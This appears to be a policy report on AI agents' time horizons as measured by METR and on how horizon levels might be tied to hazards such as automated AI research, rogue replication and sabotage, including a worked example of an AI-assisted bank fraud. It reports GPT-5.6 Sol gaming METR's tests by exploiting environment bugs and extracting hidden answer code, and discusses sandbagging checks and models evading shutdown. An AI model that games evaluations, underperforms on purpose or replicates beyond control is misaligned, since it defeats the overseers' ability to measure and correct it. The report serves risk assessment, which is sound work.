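# Linking AI time-horizon bands to specific risks

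## What a time horizon measures, and how it could signal danger

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, running commands and reading the results, until it finishes a task or gives up. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Kwa and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR has continued the measurements since.

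Time horizons appeal to policymakers because they use units anyone can understand. Some proposals divide the scale into horizon bands, such as a workday to a work-week, and treat each as a regulatory level. They link the bands to hazards such as automated AI research or long cyber campaigns, and impose heavier duties at higher bands. A workday here means 8 hours of human work, a work-week 40 and a work-month 160.

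### From human timings to a single number

METR first had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt a set of tasks, and recorded how long the successful attempts took. For tasks with no recorded success, it estimated the time. The original suite had about 170 tasks, ranging from one-second computer operations to 16 hours of work. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

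Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of the method by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two is the same size as from ten to twenty. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

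One can write the curve like this:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with h = 4 hours and k = 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks, a third of eight-hour tasks and about 9% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. A second agent with the same h but a flatter curve, k = 0.5, has an 80% time horizon of only 15 minutes, yet it succeeds on 24% of 40-hour tasks. So although the two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the shorter 80% horizon is more likely to complete a week-long job.

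Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% reading is not an independent measurement. In a note on the measure's limits by one of its main authors, METR points out that an agent's 80% time horizon can fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks. METR also rules out 99% readings there, because they would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every time bucket, with almost none of them faulty. A regulator therefore can't use this data to learn what an agent does reliably in the everyday sense.

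The hours in a time horizon measure the human labour that the agent replaces. The most common mistake is to read them as how long the agent runs. A rule that equates a work-week horizon with "can operate alone for a week" confuses these two quantities. Agents that solve a task usually do so much faster than people, so an agent could finish a work-week's worth of intrusion or research well before a weekly human check. A 50% time horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that a firm can hand over all its eight-hour tasks, since the agent would fail at half of them.

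### Values and error bars, up to November 2026

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that the doubling time (how long the best measured time horizon takes to double) was about seven months since 2019, and suspected that it had shortened from 2024.

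As the agents improved, the suite began to run out of tasks they could not do. METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate an agent's time horizon, and when an agent solves some of the hardest tasks, there is little left to set an upper limit. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped for a few weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

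When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard agent set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a time horizon of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the cheating. METR endorsed neither figure. In a scheme with bands at a workday, a work-week and a work-month, the first figure would put the model in the lowest band and the second in the highest.

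*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's most recent update, appeared on 20 November. It adds tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than those in the old suite, and models did worse on the tasks that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks of about a work-week and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. Faisal gives no uncertainty interval for the work-week figure and does not state the success rate, though METR's headline figure usually uses 50%.

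| Model | 50% time horizon | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min (95% interval) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h (95% interval) | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | above the suite's dependable range | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no reliable value | 11.3 to over 270 h, by treatment of cheating | The Decoder |
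| GPT-6 Astra (November suite) | about 40 h, success rate not stated | not given | Faisal |

The longer tasks should help with the missing upper limits, but Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so at the top of the scale METR is comparing agents with guesses about how long people take. In a pseudonymous blog post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor may not be exact, but if it applied to the new suite, a reading of 40 hours would be compatible with anything from 17 to 92. METR said of the older data that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, yet a legal threshold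 at exactly 40 hours would depend on differences of that size.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new values, that limited capacity may delay a measurement for some time after a release, and that it may skip some releases entirely. A rule that depends on a model's time horizon therefore also needs someone who is obliged to measure it.

### Precondition, proxy or clock

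Suppose a rule places heavy duties on any model with a time horizon above a work-week. Its author may treat the time horizon as a precondition, believing that the hazard takes at least a work-week of unbroken effort and that weaker agents therefore cannot cause it. The author may instead treat it as a proxy, believing that models with long horizons tend to be more capable at everything, including dangerous tasks. Or the author may care little about any single model and use the trend as a clock that shows how soon a hazard could arrive. Proposals don't always make clear which use is meant, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

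The precondition reading has the most direct logic. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justified measuring task length by noting that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. If this is also the bottleneck for a hazard, there is a required horizon at which an AI system could plausibly cause the hazard, and a model far below that horizon gives some reassurance. A model above it may still be unable to cause the hazard because it lacks something else, such as money, physical access or specialist knowledge.

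To show that a given time horizon is a precondition for a specific risk, someone has to time the hazardous work, or something close to it, with people who know how to do it. They also have to show that the work is hard to split up. If a human accomplice can cut a month-long project into half-day pieces and join up the results, the required horizon is half a day. Finally, they need success rates by task length from the hazardous field itself. Such figures now exist for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unassisted, 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. Success rates fall with task length, as the precondition claim requires. They also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve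 models, which suggests that length is only part of what stops an agent.

Retries weaken the reading further. The first invented agent above succeeds on about 9% of work-week tasks. With 25 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success would be about 91%. Real attempts by one model are not independent, since it tends to fail in the same place, so the true figure would be lower. But where an attacker can fail with little consequence and easily recognise success, a model can pose the hazard before its 50% time horizon reaches the length of the task.

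On the proxy reading, task length itself need not contribute to the danger. A model might give better help with a pathogen because it knows more biology, and have a longer time horizon because the same training made it a better programmer. Some evidence supports a link between general ability and time horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of general ability, go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. He also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal version of the index to infer a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, close to METR's November figure. Naam himself thinks such estimates far exceed what agents manage in real work. A close link would support using horizon bands as a proxy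 for general ability, but it would also mean a regulator could write the rule in terms of the index instead.

Using time horizon as a proxy for danger requires data on many models, each with both a measured time horizon and scores on dangerous-capability tests (evaluations built to measure one hazardous ability, such as network intrusion). The two measures have to correlate among models of about the same age. Nearly everything about AI models has risen with release date, so a correlation across five years of releases would show very little. The correlation also has to hold in the field where the hazard lies, because fields differ enormously. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software to tasks such as self-driving and computer use. According to a later METR note, it found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software,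 while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

The spacing of bands is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range the relation is close to linear, so bands that start at a workday avoid most of this problem, at least at the lengths where the suite had enough tasks to tell.

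Using time horizons as a clock, to forecast when AI will reach a given level, relies least on any single measurement. The forecast combines the current longest horizon, the required horizon and the doubling time. A work-month is four times a work-week, so getting from one to the other takes two doublings, or about seven months at the latest pace and fourteen at the old one. METR's original extrapolation from the long-run trend had AI reaching a work-month in 2030. If the horizon is a work-week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month around the middle of 2027.

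Errors in the level of a time horizon matter less when the horizon is used to estimate timing than when it is used as a legal threshold. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, and even the error factor of 2.3 amounts to 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler also warns that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test for this bias.

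Using time horizons as a clock requires a record of roughly accurate forecasts, but forecasts so far have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she thought the guess was much too conservative. The November figure of about a work-week is at the top of her range, though it comes from a different task suite. The trend must also come from work similar to what the hazard requires. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. A doubling time of 3.6 months may be much too fast for a hazard that depends on work nobody can check automatically.

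## Horizon levels that have been tied to particular risks

Few organisations have publicly named a task length at which a particular hazard would become a concern. The figures range from two hours to a year of human work. They appear in company safety policies, evaluators' reports, interviews and forecasts, and none is set by law.

### Anthropic's checkpoint at two to eight hours

The AI company Anthropic came closest to a working horizon trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contained a "Model Autonomy checkpoint". A model reached it by performing, on its own, a wide range of advanced software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded such tasks as possible precursors to automated AI research and to autonomous replication, in which a model earns money and spends it on running copies of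 itself that are hard to shut down.

Anthropic used the checkpoint mainly to rule out that a model had reached either of its two thresholds for AI research. It considered falling short of the checkpoint sufficient to show this. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, with two years of growth at the 2018–2024 average rate happening in one. Anthropic roughly estimated this as a thousandfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.

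Reaching the checkpoint had modest consequences. By then Anthropic would aim to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's weights against theft by non-state attackers. It would also publish a progress update and begin testing for the full thresholds. It did not promise to pause training or hold back a release. Task length was used here to decide when further tests were needed, and Anthropic's final duties depended on the results of those tests.

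Anthropic did not specify a success rate for the checkpoint, so agents with very different time horizons could be said to meet it. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours arguably reaches the bottom of the range, and an agent with an 80% time horizon of eight hours clearly covers the top. If an 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, the ratio METR expected in late 2025, the second agent has a 50% horizon of about 32 hours, sixteen times as long as the first agent's.

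Anthropic had used a more exact rule for Claude 3, an earlier model. According to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank paper that compares company policies with government guidance, a model crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the autonomy tasks, counting one success in ten attempts as a pass. IAPS objected that such a score is difficult to translate into risk to society. The objection applies equally to an unexplained number of hours.

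Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a threshold that automatically triggered higher safety standards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with the less strict checkpoint. It explained in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the levels it first considered, called for ASL-3 protection. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the company for downgrading the threshold without explaining its reasoning. The company did give its changed view as a reason in the changelog, but it cited no evidence for that view.

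Anthropic rewrote its entire scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, does not use task length to define its threshold for automated research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

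These conditions describe the hazard much more directly than a task length of two to eight hours does. They are hard for anyone outside the company to check, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding duties, may be sensible. A horizon band could serve as one of these, although Anthropic does not propose it.

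### METR's two assessments of OpenAI models

METR has made the most explicit arguments from a time horizon to a level of risk, and both of them are arguments that the risk was low. In August 2025 it assessed GPT-5 before release. According to OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to:

- speed up AI researchers by more than ten times;
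- sabotage further AI development, or strategically mislead researchers about its capabilities;
- manage "rogue replication", METR's term for autonomous replication outside human control.

METR judged that all this was true "with some margin" and would probably remain true after another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. It measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The summary in OpenAI's system card describes the model's abilities as "far from sufficient" for the three risks but does not give a time horizon that would be sufficient.

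The conclusions about sabotage and deception also drew on evidence other than the time horizon. METR searched 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose and found no clear evidence, though the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. METR also relied on OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the assessment a big step forward and warns that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

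In the second assessment, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected an upper bound of 20 hours for OpenAI's models over the next six months. METR wrote that even a 20-hour horizon was "below what we consider necessary" for catastrophic risk through AI research automation or rogue replication. It used automation to mean a speed-up of more than ten times compared with researchers who have no AI help, or some other route to very rapid AI progress.

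METR supports the claim by describing what an agent with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail to do. Such an agent would fail more than half the time at tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or setting up a system for running language models that survives hardware failures. Its 80% time horizon would be about five hours, so it would also fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks, such as building an expert AI for a new board game.

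Agents also did worse in messy settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine. Longer horizons also did not bring matching gains in productivity. METR's *Progress Report* summarises its trial with experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they had access to the AI tools of early 2025. The trial provides little evidence about agents a year later.

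METR also argues that the need for human attention limits how much AI can speed up AI research. At least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. If it took 15%, the speed-up could not exceed about 6.7 times, even if the AI wrote the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires nearly full automation with very little oversight, and an agent that fails a fifth of its day-long tasks is too unreliable for that.

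This argument is the best part of the case because it explains why reliability matters and doesn't depend on the exact horizon. But it counts only against a tenfold speed-up. A threefold speed-up in a company's research would worry many regulators, and the argument gives no reason to think that an agent with a 20-hour horizon couldn't achieve that.

METR reasons that a rogue replicating agent would have to hide from police and fraud-prevention teams, which would require reliability at operations far more complex than METR's benchmark tasks. It calls rogue replication "very unlikely" from models on the existing trend, and the tenfold speed-up "unlikely". Both judgements assume no sudden break in the trend and rely on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. METR also disclosed that OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, and warned readers against treating it as robust formal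 oversight.

METR says that the required horizon is above 20 hours but not how far above, and its report doesn't show why 20 hours is safe and 40 might not be. The November 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, twice METR's 20-hour upper bound, so METR's assurance no longer covers the best models. These models may still be unable to do what METR feared, but showing that would require a new argument.

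METR left general sabotage of AI companies out of the second assessment because it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. It acknowledged, however, that sabotage could contribute to an AI takeover even if neither of the other two hazards occurred first.

Anthropic has a sabotage threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on how a company deploys the model, which a time horizon can't measure. Neither company nor evaluator gives a figure in hours for this risk.

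In its GPT-5 assessment, METR also observed that if it had found significant risks, the best time for mitigations would already have passed. A model can speed up research or escape control inside the company before release, so a rule based on its time horizon at public release may apply too late.

### Milestones and forecasts

Other figures come from descriptions of how AI research might become automated, and nobody has committed to act when a model reaches them. OpenAI uses "research intern" for a system that handles well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Three workdays would be 24 hours of human work, close to METR's figure of 20 hours. But OpenAI presents the intern as a goal, and working under human direction demands less of a system than a time horizon of the same length, which an agent has to reach alone.

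In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Four brought up task length as a way to track progress. They described a path from the one- to two-hour software tasks that agents could then do to research projects of at least a work-week (40 hours).

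Four people out of 25 is thin support for a threshold, and the sample may not be typical, since only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. The interviews are better evidence that the hazard worries the people who work on it, since 20 of the 25 placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, though almost all favoured measures that increase transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on deployment, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

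AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives by far the longest figure. It forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called the automated coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast relies on an estimate of the time horizon on the METR trend that would indicate the milestone has arrived. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his median estimate of this 80% time horizon from three years to one year.

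The stated reason for the threefold cut in the required horizon is "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at that pace. His colleague Eli Lifland made similar revisions but arrived at mid-2030.

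Kokotajlo made a guess about an unfamiliar quantity and changed it after seeing a surprising model, which is normal for a forecaster. But a regulator who had copied the original figure into a rule would have had to cut the trigger by two thirds within a few months, based on an impression.

### What the law uses instead

Few proposals would write time horizons into law or treaties. The EU's AI Act instead uses training compute, and presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The US executive order of October 2023, since repealed, also relied mainly on compute.

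The closest proposal is in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025). Osogami, an IBM researcher, argues that training compute misses much of the danger from agents because much of their reasoning ability comes from computation after training. He proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T actions, and so raise the limit step by step. Sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions would be illegal because nobody can be confident that they are safe.

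This limit counts the agent's actions rather than hours of human work. Osogami's definition of an action covers everything from uttering a word to moving a robot arm, so an agent could do a week of human work in a few large actions or take thousands of small ones to finish a trivial task. Anyone applying the limit would first have to decide what counts as one action. However, an operator can count actions while the agent runs and stop it at the limit, which is impossible with a time horizon.

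A horizon level could also gain legal force indirectly, through the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two legal regimes that refer to these frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

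A company that put "50% time horizon of 40 hours" into such a framework might therefore be held accountable for it. This gives companies a reason to prefer vaguer wording, which Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks. All twelve companies they examined scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A threshold stated in hours of human work would be more precise, whatever its other flaws.

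### Comparing the levels

The table converts longer periods at 160 hours per work-month. It includes the EU AI Act as an example of an enacted trigger.

| Source | Status | Level | Success rate | Hazard or milestone | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | enacted rule | no time horizon; 10^25 training operations | none | systemic risk | legal duties, such as technical documentation |
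| Anthropic, 2025 policy | company commitment, since replaced | 2–8 hours | not stated | precursors to automated AI research and replication | further tests, stronger security, public update |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | company policy | no task length | none | automated AI research | security, monitoring and alignment work; published risk reports |
| METR on GPT-5, in OpenAI's system card | evaluator's judgement | no hour level; 2 h 15 min judged far too low | 50% | tenfold research speed-up, sabotage, replication | none automatic |
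| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | evaluator's judgement | above 20 hours | 50% | tenfold research speed-up, replication | none automatic |
| OpenAI's research intern | company goal | a few days | not stated | partly automated AI research | none |
| Four interviewees of Field and colleagues | researchers' expectation | 40 hours or more | not stated | autonomous research projects | none |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | forecaster's assumption | 1 year (1,920 hours), formerly 3 years | 80% | automated coder | none |
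| Osogami | proposal for regulation | T consecutive actions, no number given | none | extinction or irreversible catastrophe | ban on longer sequences |

For automated AI research, the figures range from 2 to 1,920 hours, a factor of nearly a thousand. Much of this gap exists because the sources were estimating different things, so all of them could be right. Anthropic chose two to eight hours as the level at which it would start looking harder, METR gave 20 hours as a level it thought too low for the hazard, and Kokotajlo estimated when the milestone would arrive. The low figures can help a regulator who wants a trigger for extra testing, but it would be a serious mistake to read them as the point where the danger begins.

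The gap between a work-week and a year, a factor of 48, is harder to explain away, and it comes mainly from different ideas of what has to be automated. An agent that finishes a 40-hour research project has done one job, whereas the automated coder has to replace a whole engineering staff, including people whose work on a large code base takes many months and can't be divided neatly into week-long pieces. Someone who thinks research speeds up dangerously once agents can finish single projects will accept the work-week, while someone who thinks the long, connected work limits progress will want a threshold nearer a year.

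The gap may be even wider, because the interviewees didn't mention a success rate. At METR's ratio of four to one, an 80% time horizon of one year corresponds to a 50% horizon of about four years, or 7,680 hours. If the interviewees had 50% in mind, the factor of 48 becomes 192.

The choice of tasks alone can change a model's time horizon by a factor of ten or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's suite. It reports an earlier expectation of about 4 times, and describes well over 100 as plausible. At a factor of 20, a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite would have an 800-hour horizon, or five work-months, on the easy-to-check tasks. It would be far past a 160-hour trigger on those tasks but well short of it on METR's suite. A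 horizon level in hours therefore means very little unless the tasks are specified.

The sources are closer together on replication. The bottom of Anthropic's old range and METR's floor differ by a factor of ten, again because Anthropic was marking precursors while METR was assessing an agent's full ability to survive people's attempts to shut it down. Neither has said at what horizon replication becomes likely. None of the sources in the table set a level for any hazard by timing skilled people on the hazardous work.

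## How to work out the horizon that a hazard requires

A regulator can derive a required horizon from the hazardous work itself in six steps:

1. Write the harmful scenario, including who carries it out and what help they have.
2. Split it into tasks.
3. Estimate how long each task would take a skilled person.
4. Find the longest task that the culprits could neither divide among several agents nor do themselves.
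5. Decide how often an agent must succeed at that task for the scenario to be plausible.
6. Use a success curve to convert the length and the success rate into a 50% time horizon.

Each step involves choices that together can move the answer across several horizon bands. The bank fraud example below and its working times are invented.

### Writing the scenario and splitting it into tasks

Suppose two fraudsters who can't program want to copy a bank's website, lure customers to it over three months and steal their savings. They have an AI agent and a little money. The scenario has to be this specific because nobody can time the tasks in a category as broad as "AI-enabled fraud".

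The main choice is how capable to assume the culprits are. A gang with its own programmers would need less from the agent, which lowers the required horizon. But that gang could commit the fraud without AI, so restricting the agent would prevent little. A regulator worried about new harm should assume the weakest group that the agent would make dangerous. Culprits will also look for the easiest route, so it helps to write several versions of the scenario and use the lowest horizon among them.

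| Task | Skilled-human time | Can the fraudsters divide it or do it themselves? | Longest piece left for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the copied site and its software | 160 h | no, they can't program | 160 h |
| Write 2,000 personal messages to customers | 500 h | yes, each message is separate | 15 min |
| Open accounts to receive the money | 20 h | yes, they do it themselves | none |
| Keep the site running while the bank tries to take it down | 40 h | no, each fix depends on the last | 40 h |

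The fraud lasts three months but requires a horizon shorter than three months of working time (480 hours). The fraudsters spend most of those months waiting for customers to reply, and a time horizon doesn't include waiting. It includes only labour that METR, in its January 2026 note on the measure's limits, calls *serial*, meaning that each step can't start until the one before is finished.

The required horizon is 160 hours, the length of the building job, which is the longest piece of work in the table. The table's total of 720 hours is too high because 500 of those hours go on messages that an agent can write one by one.

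### Estimating the human time

The estimates have to assume the same kind of worker as the time horizons they will be compared with. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, like a newly hired contractor. Someone who has done similar work for years can be as much as ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. A job that an experienced fraud programmer estimates at 16 hours could therefore be 160 hours on METR's scale.

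Smaller differences in method matter too. METR uses the geometric mean of successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow workers. According to its January note, an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A regulator has to use the same convention for the hazardous tasks and the benchmark, whichever one it prefers.

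The best evidence would come from timing several people on a harmless copy of the task. Asking experts is cheaper but gives only rough answers. In March, METR (2026) compared its estimates with the times people later took, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. If an expert estimates 40 hours, the true length could therefore easily be 10 hours, which is just over a workday, or 160 hours, which is a full work-month.

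A single successful timing is only slightly better, with 80% of such timings falling within a factor of about three of the true time. If the errors are independent, as METR's noise model assumes, averaging four successful timings would narrow this to a factor of about 1.7. For the building job, that means paying four programmers for a month each. A government agency setting a national rule could afford this, but few evaluators could do it for every hazard.

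### Dividing the work and getting human help

METR counts work as one task only if nobody can trivially split it into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

To apply this to a hazard, one can ask whether a manager could split the work among people who never speak to each other. The fraudsters' messages pass this test, so many copies of an agent with a one-hour horizon could write them at once. Anyone who missed this would set the required horizon at 500 hours and wrongly conclude that today's agents can't do the task.

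Human help lowers the required horizon in the same way. METR's older tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with a person, so its time-horizon measurements describe an agent working alone. METR says it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could manage a three-year project entirely alone or only with a manager's usual feedback. There is no right answer because the tasks don't test this.

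If a programmer joined the fraudsters, she could design the software, split the work into twenty 8-hour tasks for agents and combine the results. The longest remaining task would be the 40-hour job of keeping the site up, so the required horizon would fall from 160 hours to 40. A regulator should therefore state how much skilled human labour the scenario allows, such as "no expert help" or "one programmer, part-time".

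Agents may also do better on shorter pieces because they have less interaction history to handle. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes research on agents that browse the web. Success rates of 40–50% on short versions of a task could fall below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history of interaction, even though the agent still had the relevant information. One proposed remedy is to let the agent do each subtask in a separate branch and keep only a short summary. If this works well, agents could do some of the dividing themselves, and it would be harder to distinguish a long task from many short ones.

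### Choosing a success rate and converting it

An employer and a criminal need very different success rates. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. A criminal who can discard failed attempts may need only 10%. The number of people likely to try also matters. If a hundred groups each attempt a fraud once, a 10% success rate would produce about ten successful frauds. For a hazard that could kill thousands, a regulator might reasonably consider even a 1% success rate too high.

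Once the success rate is settled, the curve from the first section gives the required horizon:

h = L × (q / (1 − q))^(1/k)

Here L is the length of the task in skilled-human time, q is the success rate the scenario needs, and h and k are the 50% horizon and the steepness, as before. The steepness has to come from a real or assumed model. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has k = 0.845. The ratio between those horizons is about five, within the range of four to six that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports.

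| Success rate needed | Required 50% horizon, 40-hour task | Required 50% horizon, 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 h | 12 h |
| 50% | 40 h | 160 h |
| 80% | 206 h | 825 h |
| 98% | about 4,000 h | about 16,000 h |

The choice of success rate affects the result more than any other step. The last row is only an illustration, because METR's data can't support readings at such high success rates.

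In the fraud, the fraudsters can throw away a broken site and build another, so a 10% success rate may be enough for the building job, which requires a horizon of 12 hours. They get only one attempt at keeping the site running, because the bank's customers will have been warned if it fails. At a 50% success rate, this job requires a horizon of 40 hours.

The shorter job therefore sets the required horizon. When tasks need different success rates, picking the longest is only a first approximation. It is safer to convert every task that remains after step 4 and take the highest result, which for this version of the fraud is 40 hours before any margin.

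The table also shows that a model's time horizon can be much longer than the tasks people can safely delegate to it. On this curve, the 16-hour model succeeds 98% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer might not trust it with anything longer, but a criminal who can retry might sensibly give it the 160-hour job. A regulator who judged the danger by what companies delegate would badly underestimate it.

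METR warns that doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if the agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

### Why the long end of the curve is fragile

The same curve can show what the 16-hour model would do on longer tasks:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^0.845)

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds on about 32% of 40-hour tasks and 12.5% of 160-hour tasks. If it makes ten independent attempts at a 160-hour task, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%. So with ten attempts, a model could probably do a job ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

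These figures are extrapolations. According to METR's March analysis, the task suite METR used at the time had no task longer than 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same relation between human time and difficulty. Other curves through or near the same readings give very different figures.

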